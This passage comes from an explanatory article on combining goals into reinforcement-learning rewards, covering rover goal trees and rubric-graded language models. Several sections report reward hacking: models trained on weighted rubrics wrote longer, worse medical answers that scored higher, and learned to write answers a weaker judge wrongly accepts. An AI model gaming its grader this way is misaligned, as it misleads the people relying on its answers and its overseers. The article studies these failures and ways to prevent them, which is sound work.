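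The developer could also reward changes in cost, much as Schwan and Glesner's distance measure rewards changes in distance:

reward = cost before the step − cost after the step

Without discounting, the return is then the starting cost minus the final cost, regardless of the number of steps. A rover that starts at a cost of 0.16 gets a return of 0.06 if it finishes parked at 0.10, and −0.27 if it finishes by crashing at 0.43. The clock leaf would still penalise slow parking, but in proportion to the time taken. But a rover could bump a car, back away and recover all the reward it had lost, so contact would need a separate penalty that backing away doesn't cancel.

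These remedies follow from the arithmetic, and nobody has yet tested them on a GO4RES rover.

### Rewarding one subtask at a time

A weighted AND node rewards progress on its subgoals in any order, which is how the pendulum could get half the reward for hanging still. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026), Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues instead reward subtasks in sequence. They use a behaviour tree, a structure that roboticists use to choose a robot's next action. At each step, a program goes through the subtasks in order and stops at the first incomplete one.

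In one task, an agent has to open the door to a room, pick up a key there, unlock another door and reach a goal behind it. Each subtask has two conditions, that the agent is near the relevant object and that it has completed the subtask. The agent gets a reward when the current condition becomes true. If it undoes a completed subtask, for example by dropping the key, it gets a penalty and the tree returns to that subtask. Finishing the whole task earns an additional reward.

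The tree can also limit the agent's actions, which is called action masking. While the agent is heading to a door, it can only turn and move forward. Once it is next to the door, it can turn or open the door.

Potteiger and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write the subtasks and conditions, and used a logic solver to look for mistakes. ChatGPT-5 initially defined the door subtask as complete when the door was open. But an agent standing in the doorway hid the door from view, so the condition became false and the agent would have lost its reward for walking through. After the solver flagged the problem, ChatGPT-5 added the case where the door is hidden to the condition.

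PPO agents were trained four times on each of five groups of tasks, with and without random failures such as dropping a key. Agents rewarded only for completing the whole task almost never succeeded. In the task with the key and two doors, the behaviour tree with action masking reached an average success rate of at least 80%, compared with at most 70% for the versions without masking.

Penalties for undoing a subtask made a large difference in a task where a robot had to move a block to one of two targets. Agents almost always failed with one-time rewards that never reversed, but succeeded more than 60% of the time with the behaviour tree. Masking sometimes lowered success slightly in this task, probably because it ruled out better solutions.

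Potteiger and colleagues also moved agents trained on a delivery task from a simple grid to a realistic drone simulator, where they tested navigation over 100 episodes:

| Reward | Success without random failures | Success with random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 0% | 0% |
| One-time reward for each subtask | 5% | 57% |
| Behaviour tree | 94% | 45% |
| Behaviour tree with action masking | 97% | 94% |

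The behaviour tree alone did worse than one-time rewards when there were random failures, so masking accounts for much of the 94%. Potteiger and colleagues did not compare their method with a weighted goal tree.

For the pendulum, the sequence "get upright, then slow down" would give no reward for hanging still. But the developer has to know a workable order in advance, and many goals don't have one. The rover could reach the bay first and straighten up afterwards, but it has to avoid collisions the whole time. A developer could use a sequence for the parking manoeuvre and penalise collisions separately at every step.

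## Weighted criteria as rewards for language models

Researchers who train language models also have to combine several goals into one reward. They can't write a program that checks whether medical advice or an essay is good, so they write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric. A second language model, called a judge, grades the answer against the rubric, and the grades are combined into a reward.

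### From a list of criteria to a reward

In the simplest version, the judge gives 1 for each criterion that the answer meets and 0 for each one it doesn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies how the choice of formula affects training, writes the usual one as:

reward = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (total of the positive weights)

Here s is the judge's verdict on a criterion and w is the criterion's weight. Behaviour that the answer should avoid gets a negative weight, and the program clips the result to the range 0 to 1. If all the weights are positive, this is the same calculation as a GO4RES AND node with scores at its leaves.

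Most of the systems below train with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Real trees and flat lists

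Most rubrics are flat lists. The closest to a goal tree comes from Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, who train language models to use tools such as web search safely. Their reward has two levels. The program first averages yes-or-no criteria, such as "must not call this tool", within each of four dimensions and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the dimensions, with weights that depend on the type of request:

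| Type of request | Tool use | Tool arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Helpfulness therefore has 67% of the weight for a benign request, 29% for a sensitive one and none for a harmful one. GO4RES uses the same weights in every situation.

Some criteria are strict, and violating one gives its whole dimension a penalty score. High scores on other dimensions can offset this penalty. If the penalty is −1 and the other dimensions are perfect, an agent that breaks a strict rule about tool use gets 0 on a harmful request, 0.41 on a sensitive one and 0.78 on a benign one.

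On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this reward cut the average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward. The model's score on a general test of tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. When Loye and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, removing the response dimension lowered safety by 12 points, while removing the argument dimension raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. Letting a language model choose the weights for each task worked about as well as fixing them by hand.

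*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for sources and write long reports, and uses a tree only to find the criteria. A language model splits a topic into narrower questions, looks for documents that answer each one, and stops when it can't find useful subquestions or evidence for them. The leaves supply the criteria, much as refining goals supplies measurements in GO4RES. But half of the total reward is a flat weighted average of the judge's scores, and the rest comes from rewards for format, citations and searching.

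In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent that splits a task into a tree of subtasks and hands them to copies of itself. Before each copy starts, its parent writes a flat weighted rubric for the subtask. The copy's score is 0 if it doesn't complete the subtask and the rubric's weighted sum otherwise. These scores aren't combined up the tree, because each copy trains on its own score and the root trains on whether the whole task succeeded. Rubrics from an untrained agent helped little, so they also trained the agent to write criteria that rank verified successes above verified failures.

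### Higher scores from worse answers

Weighted sums let success on one criterion compensate for failure on another, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how much this matters in medical advice. The paper trains the small model Qwen3-4B with the usual formula and scores its answers in two ways. "Coverage" uses detailed criteria for each question, similar to those in training. "Appropriateness" uses physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

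Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The incentive is visible before any training. The table shows how small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions change the reward, in points out of 100. The last column uses the same criteria in groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

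| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowers the score by about as much as a harmless paraphrase raises it, so an answer that drops the advice and names one extra item can score much higher than before. A model that often gets the decision wrong can earn the same reward more easily by mentioning things it already knows than by getting the decision right.

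### One critical criterion and four easy ones

Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion, telling the parent to seek emergency care, and four easy ones, such as mentioning fluids. The table compares four ways of combining them. In the "two groups" column, the first group contains the critical criterion and the first two easy ones, and has 60% of the weight. The second group contains the other two easy ones.

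| Criteria that the answer meets | Equal weights | Critical weight tripled | Two groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical only | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Critical and first two easy | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four easy only | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, an answer that misses the emergency but meets the four easy criteria gets 0.80, more than an answer that catches it and meets two of the others. Tripling the critical weight reverses that ranking, but an answer that meets only the four easy criteria still scores higher than one that meets only the critical criterion. Grouping doesn't fix this, because an answer gets no credit for the critical criterion until it meets the rest of that group. Only the gate, which sets the reward to 0 whenever the critical criterion fails, ranks every answer that catches the emergency above the one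 that misses it.

Grouping does change what the model gains by improving. If it meets each criterion independently with some probability, a small increase in one probability raises the expected reward by:

increase × group's share of the weight × probability of meeting the rest of the group

Suppose the model meets the critical criterion 20% of the time and each easy one 90% of the time. Under the equal-weight sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the expected reward. In the first group, the same increase adds about 0.049 for the critical criterion and only 0.011 for an easy one.

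### What grouping changed in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models on several versions of the medical reward, with three runs for each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
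| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric, the paper's own method, recovered a little more. It has a language model rewrite each group as a short description and add a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

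Tripling the weights of the critical criteria didn't help. This is less surprising given that these criteria made up only 13.5% of the list. If all the weights started equal, the other criteria still had more than half of the total weight after the change.

A strict AND doesn't seem essential, since partial credit within each group worked about as well, as did asking the judge for one overall score. In all these versions, a criterion no longer earns a fixed amount by itself, but none of them restored appropriateness to its level before training. The program still adds the groups together, and ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters.

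The harm also depends on the subject. On a similar measure, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The paper does not explain this improvement.

### Gates for essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a gate into a reward for questions about images, such as reading a chart or solving a geometry problem. They mark each criterion as essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a failure, and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 counts as partly met. The rule is:

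```
if any essential criterion fails:                    reward = 0
if two or more essential criteria are partly met:    reward = 0
otherwise:                                           reward = weighted sum
```

Repetitive text or an unwanted mix of languages also sets the reward to 0. Meeting additional criteria can therefore raise the reward for a sound answer, but not for one that gets an essential point wrong.

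Yu and colleagues compared this reward with a standard one that checks only the final answer. The untrained model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. With three different training sets, the standard reward raised this average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and the new reward raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The new reward also has detailed criteria and a specially trained judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

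A gate gives the same reward, 0, to every answer that fails it. An answer that gets four of five essential points right scores no higher than one that gets none right, so the reward doesn't push the model from the second toward the first. With GRPO, a group provides no training signal if all its answers fail the gate. For a group of eight, this happens about 17% of the time if the model passes the gate 20% of the time, and about 66% of the time if it passes 5% of the time.

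ProRubric had a similar problem with a single group. In about two-thirds of the sampled sets of answers, every answer received the same reward. Appropriateness didn't suffer, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups. A gate is therefore easier to use on a task that the model already gets right fairly often.

In Yu and colleagues' method, the gate can also be stricter than it appears, because the program first rescales each criterion's scores within the group of answers so that scores bunched above 0.9 spread out. Suppose two essential criteria measure how accurately an answer copies text from an image, and the group's scores on both range from 0.9 to 1, all above the passing threshold. Rescaling changes that range to 0.5 to 1, so a score of 0.98 becomes 0.9. By the formulas, an answer that scored 0.98 on both criteria then counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria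 and gets a reward of 0.

### When the judge is wrong

A gate increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. Wrongly failing one of ten equally weighted criteria lowers a weighted sum by a tenth of the full reward, while wrongly failing an essential criterion used as a gate reduces the whole reward to 0. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, about 40% of perfect answers to a question with ten essential criteria will get 0.

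Yu and colleagues reduce these errors by giving the judge less to decide. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value or the image, because it might copy the value, or work out the answer from the image, and credit the response with it.

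Yu and colleagues also trained the judge, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. It still made at least one mistake on 12.7% of answers, which had about three criteria each. On answers they wrote to fool it, for example by using impressive mathematics to hide a missing result, it wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time. Without the checking program, that rate rose to 21.2%.

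Training can teach a model to write answers that a judge wrongly accepts. In the medical experiments, two judges graded answers on the physicians' criteria, one from the same family as the training judge and one stronger. In 27.5% of all verdicts on the untrained model's answers, the first judge gave a pass and the stronger judge gave a fail. After training with the weighted sum, this rose to about 45%. The answers often still contained the key advice, but deep in the text, and the weaker judge was more likely than the stronger one to count it.

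The stronger judge is imperfect too. Its agreement with physicians on these criteria was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, and was lowest on complex responses. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum, one in 66% and the other in 94% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference.

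### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge can also distort the weights without making outright mistakes. Some systems use the judge's confidence as the score, so a confident "yes" gives a large positive number and a confident "no" a large negative one. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain as the gap between its average score on answers that meet it and its average score on answers that don't. A criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by this gap, much as a leaf's influence depends on its measurement range.

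Suppose a rubric has one clear criterion, such as "includes a title", and two vague ones about tone. The judge gives 8 or −8 on the clear criterion but only 3 or −3 on the vague ones. Answer A meets both vague criteria, and answer B meets only the clear one:

- A = (−8 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ −0.67
- B = (8 − 3 − 3) / 3 ≈ 0.67

B gets the higher reward although it meets fewer criteria, all the weights are equal and every verdict is correct.

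To correct this, Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that its gap was 1, using the true labels to calculate the gaps, but the results got worse. With a small judge on one dataset, the share of groups of answers in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened because rescaling also magnifies random errors in the scores on vague criteria relative to those on clear ones. In the example, an error of 2 points becomes 0.125 on the clear criterion, where the gap is 16, but 0.33 on a vague one, where the gap is 6.

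Their alternative limits extreme scores. For each group of answers, the program splits all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. In the example, this range is −3 to 3, so A gets 1 and B gets −1. On the same dataset, clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. When Fan and colleagues used the rewards to train a small model, its result on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with unclipped scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones.

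Yes-or-no verdicts don't remove the imbalance. If a judge is always right about one criterion, the gap between its pass rates for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't is 1. If it passes 70% of the answers that meet another criterion and 30% of those that don't, the gap is only 0.4. Yes-or-no verdicts also produce many ties, and the share of correctly ordered groups fell to 31.4%.

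Fan and colleagues also found that the dataset's official importance weights were unreliable. Compared with equal weights, they lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. But the test's "correct" order ranks answers by how many criteria they meet, so importance weights had little chance of improving accuracy.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

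Some criteria make sense only if others hold. An answer shouldn't get full credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose marks for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. A flat sum applies the credit and the penalty anyway. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model draw arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. A criterion can depend on several others, so the result is a graph rather than a tree.

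For a criterion with one condition, the adjusted score is:

q = p × [c + (1 − c) × λ]

Here p is the judge's score for the criterion, c is the adjusted score of the condition, and λ is the fraction of the credit that remains if the condition fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the use of evidence but 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for it. The adjusted score for the use of evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. If a criterion has several conditions, the program multiplies p by one such bracket for each condition.

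In training runs on medical, writing and legal tasks, this method raised one model's average score from 66.4 with a flat sum to 72.6, and another's from 66.6 to 73.9. A hard gate on the same graph, which removes all credit when a condition fails, scored 64.0 and 64.1, below the flat sum. On human-labelled cases, the soft version kept 65% of the credit that answers deserved, while the hard gate kept 23%. Placing the graph's arrows at random didn't help, so the gain depends on identifying the right conditions.

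Lv and colleagues also compared rules for combining conditions when a criterion has more than one. The product scored 72.6, the geometric mean 70.5, the ordinary average 69.4 and the maximum 68.8. The maximum acts as an OR because any one condition is enough, but the conditions in these graphs were prerequisites, not alternatives. Lv and colleagues list alternatives among the relations that their method doesn't cover, so the result provides little evidence about how a genuine OR node would work in training.

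### What carries over to control tasks

A weighted sum creates the same incentives whether the scores come from a judge or a sensor. Each leaf contributes its share of the reward however easy it is to satisfy, as in the pendulum example, where hanging still gave half the reward. The experiments with language models suggest that changing how the goals are combined can help when raising a weight doesn't.

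A developer who adds a gate to GO4RES has to reverse it, because the rover's formula is a cost and 0 is its best value. Setting the cost to 1 at any step with contact would correct the earlier comparison, in which a fast collision scored better than a slow, safe attempt. But it wouldn't remove the incentive to crash, because a crash that ends the episode early could still have a lower total cost than parking.

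This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models because they are scored once, at the end of the answer. GRPO also subtracts the group's average, so using 1 − cost instead of −cost makes no difference. But a separate score for unfinished work can bring the problem back. RUBAS gives −0.5 to any attempt that runs out of space, while a finished attempt can score as low as −1. By that formula, an attempt that would score below −0.5 if finished gets a higher score by not finishing.

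Timing also matters for gates. A judge grades a complete answer, but the rover may be rewarded at every step. If "inside the bay" gated each of those rewards, the rover would have no guidance on its way to the bay. A gate on a condition that should hold throughout, such as not touching another car, doesn't have this problem.

Soft dependencies look easier to transfer because they need only the current values. A developer could make alignment depend on being centred in the bay, with λ = 0.2. A perfectly aligned rover far outside the bay would then get 0.2 for alignment instead of 1. This resembles the condition that Lee and colleagues' system added for pushing a package with both hands, but nobody appears to have tested it in a compiled goal tree.

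The rover's sensors can be noisy or badly placed, but they avoid one problem with a judge, which can score a wrong answer as correct because it is written confidently. Some leaves' values may still differ more between successful and failed attempts than others' do, and a leaf whose value barely differs has little influence whatever its weight. A developer can check for this by recording each leaf's average value in successful and failed attempts. If a vision-language model scores the robot's behaviour from video, as in Lee and colleagues' system, the judge's errors affect the reward too.

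## What can be proved about the reward and what must be tested

Some properties of a compiled reward follow from the combination rules alone. Chan and colleagues don't state them as theorems, but the proofs are short, and a developer can check most of the conditions by looking at the tree. As before, the values in the rover's tree are costs.

### Range and monotonicity

The root returns a cost between 0 and 1 if every leaf does, no weight is negative, every AND node has at least one positive weight, and no weight at an OR node exceeds 1. The proof works up the tree from the leaves. An AND node outputs a weighted average of its children's costs, which lies between the lowest and the highest of them. An OR node multiplies each child's cost by a weight between 0 and 1, which keeps it in that range, and outputs one of the results.

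The condition on OR weights matters mostly for the maximum, where one large weight can push the result out of range. A minimum stays in range if at least one of its weights is at most 1, because it can't exceed that child's weighted cost. If the developer changed G8 to a maximum and gave the radar a weight of 2, the highest possible root cost would be about 1.27.

Improving a leaf never makes the root worse, as long as no weight is negative and the other leaves stay the same. This is because multiplying by a weight, adding, and taking a minimum or maximum never raise the output when one input falls. If only AND nodes with positive weights lie above the leaf, the root always improves, by the leaf's effective weight times the change. Below an OR node, the improvement may have no effect. With some smooth substitutes for the minimum and maximum, including Varnai and Dimarogonas's formula, improving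 a leaf can make the root worse.

In practice, the other leaves rarely stay the same. For example, driving into a narrow bay improves centring but worsens closeness. The property also carries over to whole attempts only if they have the same length. If one rover does at least as well as another on every leaf at every step for 100 steps, it gets at least as good a return. But an attempt that ends early avoids all later penalties, so a rover that crashes can get a higher return than one that parks.

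### What the best policy can and can't improve

If a tree has only AND nodes and all its weights are positive, no policy can get a higher return than the best policy on one leaf without getting a lower return on another. The return of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the returns, so a policy that did better on one leaf and no worse on the others would have a higher weighted total than the best policy, which is impossible. The argument fails if a leaf's weight is 0, because a policy could then do better on that leaf without changing the total.

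The rover's tree has one OR node, G8. The proof still works if G8 counts as a single subgoal, but it doesn't cover the lidar and radar leaves separately.

A policy that maximises the minimum of several returns has a weaker guarantee: no other policy can improve all of them at once. Another policy may still improve one without lowering the others, as in Röpke's example of (1, 1) and (1, 2). The same holds for a policy that maximises the maximum.

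GO4RES takes the minimum at each step, so even the weaker guarantee fails. Suppose one policy alternates between costs of (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two alternatives, while another has costs of (0.1, 0.1) at every step. The minimum is always 0 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second, so the first gets the better reward even though its average cost on each alternative is 0.5, five times that of the second. This matters when the agent has to stick to one alternative, like the rover that had to stay in one lane.

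### What the proofs leave open

An optimal policy may still fail the root goal. If the bay is too narrow for the rover, some policy is still optimal, and the proofs apply to it.

Training may also fail to find the best policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated returns. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* that it converges on the best values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Methods that replace the table with a neural network, as continuous sensor readings usually require, lose this guarantee.

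Finally, the tree may not express what its author meant. With the MIN label at G8, the rover's tree meets every condition for range and monotonicity but still gives the best possible closeness value to a rover with its front against a wall and open space elsewhere.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Some goals are out of reach for any reward that depends only on the latest step. Suppose a rover has to pass two gates on the same side, either left both times or right both times, and nothing it senses at the second gate shows which side it took at the first. Let a be the reward at the first gate and b the discounted reward at the second. The two acceptable routes and the two unacceptable ones have these combined returns:

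- Acceptable: (a_left + b_left) + (a_right + b_right)
- Unacceptable: (a_left + b_right) + (a_right + b_left)

The totals are equal, so the acceptable routes can't both score higher than both of the unacceptable ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that, for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho (2026) restate this general result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Changing the shape of a goal tree doesn't remove this limit. To remove it, a leaf would have to record the earlier choice, and the agent would have to be able to observe that record.

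Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a step-by-step reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from standard expected utility theory, and a developer who always puts safety first violates one of these, continuity. Suppose the developer prefers neat parking to crooked parking, and crooked parking to a crash. Continuity requires some probability of a crash at which the developer would be indifferent between certain crooked parking and a gamble that ends in either neat parking or a crash. If the developer rejects every such gamble, no weights can fully capture that preference, although a very large weight may come close.

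The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about what happens when the same experience comes before two different histories. It has to scale the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that experience. In symbols, where t is the experience, h is the history that follows and u is its value:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Suppose a developer values one bump at −1 and two bumps at −100. The first bump then lowers the value by 1 and the second by 99, so the factor would have to be 99. Adding the number of bumps to the agent's observations, as Schwan and Glesner do with safety violations, solves this by making the first and second bumps different experiences.

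More expressive alternatives also have gaps. Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and argue that none both expresses everything the others can and is easy to optimise with current techniques. In linear temporal logic, each attempt either satisfies a formula or doesn't. In a world without chance, such a formula can't rank neat parking above crooked parking and crooked parking above a crash, but an ordinary reward can. An ordinary reward can't express "succeed at least half the time, and more often is no better", because if success is rewarded, succeeding more often is always better.

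### Guarantees from formal task languages

Formal task languages define success for a whole attempt, so they can support guarantees that a weighted tree can't. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), use a language called SPECTRL. It has four constructions:

- **achieve b**: reach a state where condition b holds
- **φ ensuring b**: carry out task φ with b true throughout
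- **φ₁; φ₂**: carry out φ₁ and then φ₂
- **φ₁ or φ₂**: carry out either task

The rover's task could be "achieve parked ensuring no contact". Because "or" applies to the whole attempt, a developer can require the rover to stay in the left lane or stay in the right lane all the way to the end of a track, and a rover that switches lanes fails.

DiRL, an algorithm by Jothimurugan and colleagues, converts the specification into a graph in which each edge is a subtask. It trains a separate policy for each edge it needs and searches for the path most likely to succeed. They prove that an attempt satisfies the specification exactly when it satisfies the graph, so the conversion doesn't change the specification's meaning. GO4RES has no equivalent result, because it doesn't define when an attempt has met the root goal.

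They also prove that the chance of satisfying the whole specification is at least the product of the success rates along the chosen path. If the rover reaches the right aisle in 90% of attempts and then parks without contact in 80% of those, the whole task succeeds at least 72% of the time. This bound doesn't guarantee that training will produce good policies for the edges. DiRL also has to estimate the success rates from simulation, and it assumes the simulator can restart from any state the agent has already visited.

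In a simulated building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned tasks whose graphs had up to 16 edges, and the training it needed grew roughly in line with the number of edges. None of the other methods tested learned a task with more than four edges.

Reward machines are automata that track an agent's progress. Levina and colleagues note that once the agent can observe the machine's state, the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the usual guarantees. But the machine grows exponentially with the number of subtasks that the agent can do in any order, like most subgoals under an AND node. Just recording which of ten subtasks are complete takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Levina and colleagues reduce the problem by learning a separate policy for each subtask and choosing the order at a higher level.

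Neither approach checks that the developer wrote down the right task. That takes testing, and much of it can happen before any training.

### Ranking short attempts

A developer can start by writing a few short attempts that are easy to rank from best to worst and checking that their returns follow the same ranking. Knox and colleagues applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

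For the rover, the attempts should include successful parking, a half-finished job, idling and a crash. Suppose the half-finished attempt costs 3.2 over the first 20 steps, after which the rover sits across the line for 80 steps at 0.2 each. The other totals come from the previous examples. The last column charges a crashed rover for the steps it skipped:

| Attempt, from best to worst | −cost | 1 − cost | −cost, skipped steps charged |
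|---|---|---|---|
| Parks in 20 steps | −3.2 | 16.8 | −3.2 |
| Stops across the line | −19.2 | 80.8 | −19.2 |
| Idles for 100 steps | −30 | 70 | −30 |
| Crashes on step 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 | −43 |
| Agreement with the intended order | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The bottom row is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced for comparing a reward with a person's rankings. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

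(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Four attempts make six pairs. The plain negated cost wrongly ranks the crash above the other three attempts but ranks those three correctly among themselves, so P and Q are both 3 and the result is 0.

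Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping can't change the coefficient in tasks without a time limit if the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states. So it makes sense to start all the test attempts from the same position. A small number of attempts can be enough. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues also used, coefficients from 12 attempts correlated highly with those from 1,200.

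In the same study, 11 people with reinforcement-learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with an added chart of the rankings. The "expert" rankings came from the task's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human judgments.

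The coefficient weights all pairs equally, so ranking a crash and idling in the wrong order lowers it as much as misordering two nearly identical parking jobs. A developer should therefore also check the critical pairs individually.

### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can rank all the attempts correctly and still accept far too much risk. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the success rate p at which trying is worth exactly as much as staying put:

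return(idle) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

With the values in the last column of the table, attempting the manoeuvre and idling are equally good when −30 = −3.2p − 43(1 − p), where p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. This gives p ≈ 0.33, so the rover would do better to attempt the manoeuvre than to idle even if it crashed in almost two-thirds of its attempts.

Raising the weight of collision avoidance can't fix this, because the fixed range that keeps the leaves comparable also caps the root cost at 1. If a crash made the root cost 1 at all 100 steps and the other totals stayed the same, attempting the task would still score better than idling even if up to 28% of attempts crashed. Lowering that limit to one crash in 1,000 attempts would require a total crash cost of about 26,800. The developer would have to add a penalty that large outside the tree or make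 idling much less costly.

Knox and colleagues convert p into the distance per crash that a reward function would accept. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

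Such a large collision penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

The developer should also calculate how many ordinary steps would add the same penalty as each failure that doesn't end the episode. One step of full-force contact adds 0.273 to the rover's penalty, about as much as 1.7 steps of ordinary parking at 0.16 each. The rover would therefore lower its total penalty by pressing against another car for one step if that saved two steps of parking.

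### Varying the weights

If the developer has recorded the leaf values for each attempt, a program can recalculate the returns under new weights without any training. It can halve and double each weight in turn and report which pairs of attempts switch order. A weight needs careful thought if a small change to it would reorder a pair, but probably doesn't need it if the weight can vary widely without affecting any important pair.

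The results also show when tuning the weights cannot help. In the earlier example, crashing still scored higher than parking even with a weight of 100 on collision avoidance, so the problem had to be how the episode ended.

Another check is to set each weight to 0 in turn. If no pair of test attempts changes order, either the attempts don't cover that goal or its leaf has little influence. At G8, this check would expose the mistake with the minimum, because setting the lidar's weight to 0 would also stop the radar from counting.

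All eight self-driving projects that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved well. Knox and colleagues consider this appropriate when developers are tuning guidance that they keep separate from the true objective, or when they are correcting the objective because the agent's behaviour has changed their understanding of what they want.

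### Asking someone else to read the tree

The person who drew a tree will find it hard to notice if it means something other than what they intended. The user study by Rani and colleagues shows how easily people make this kind of mistake, even with simple goals. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car and specified objectives that would produce the same behaviour, once as a list of facts to achieve and once as a table of scores.

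Only 18% of the goal specifications were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase." The robot put the suitcase down at the end, so including this fact made the goal impossible. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to highlight facts that became false, five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In another version, which scored facts without reference to actions, both figures were 67%.

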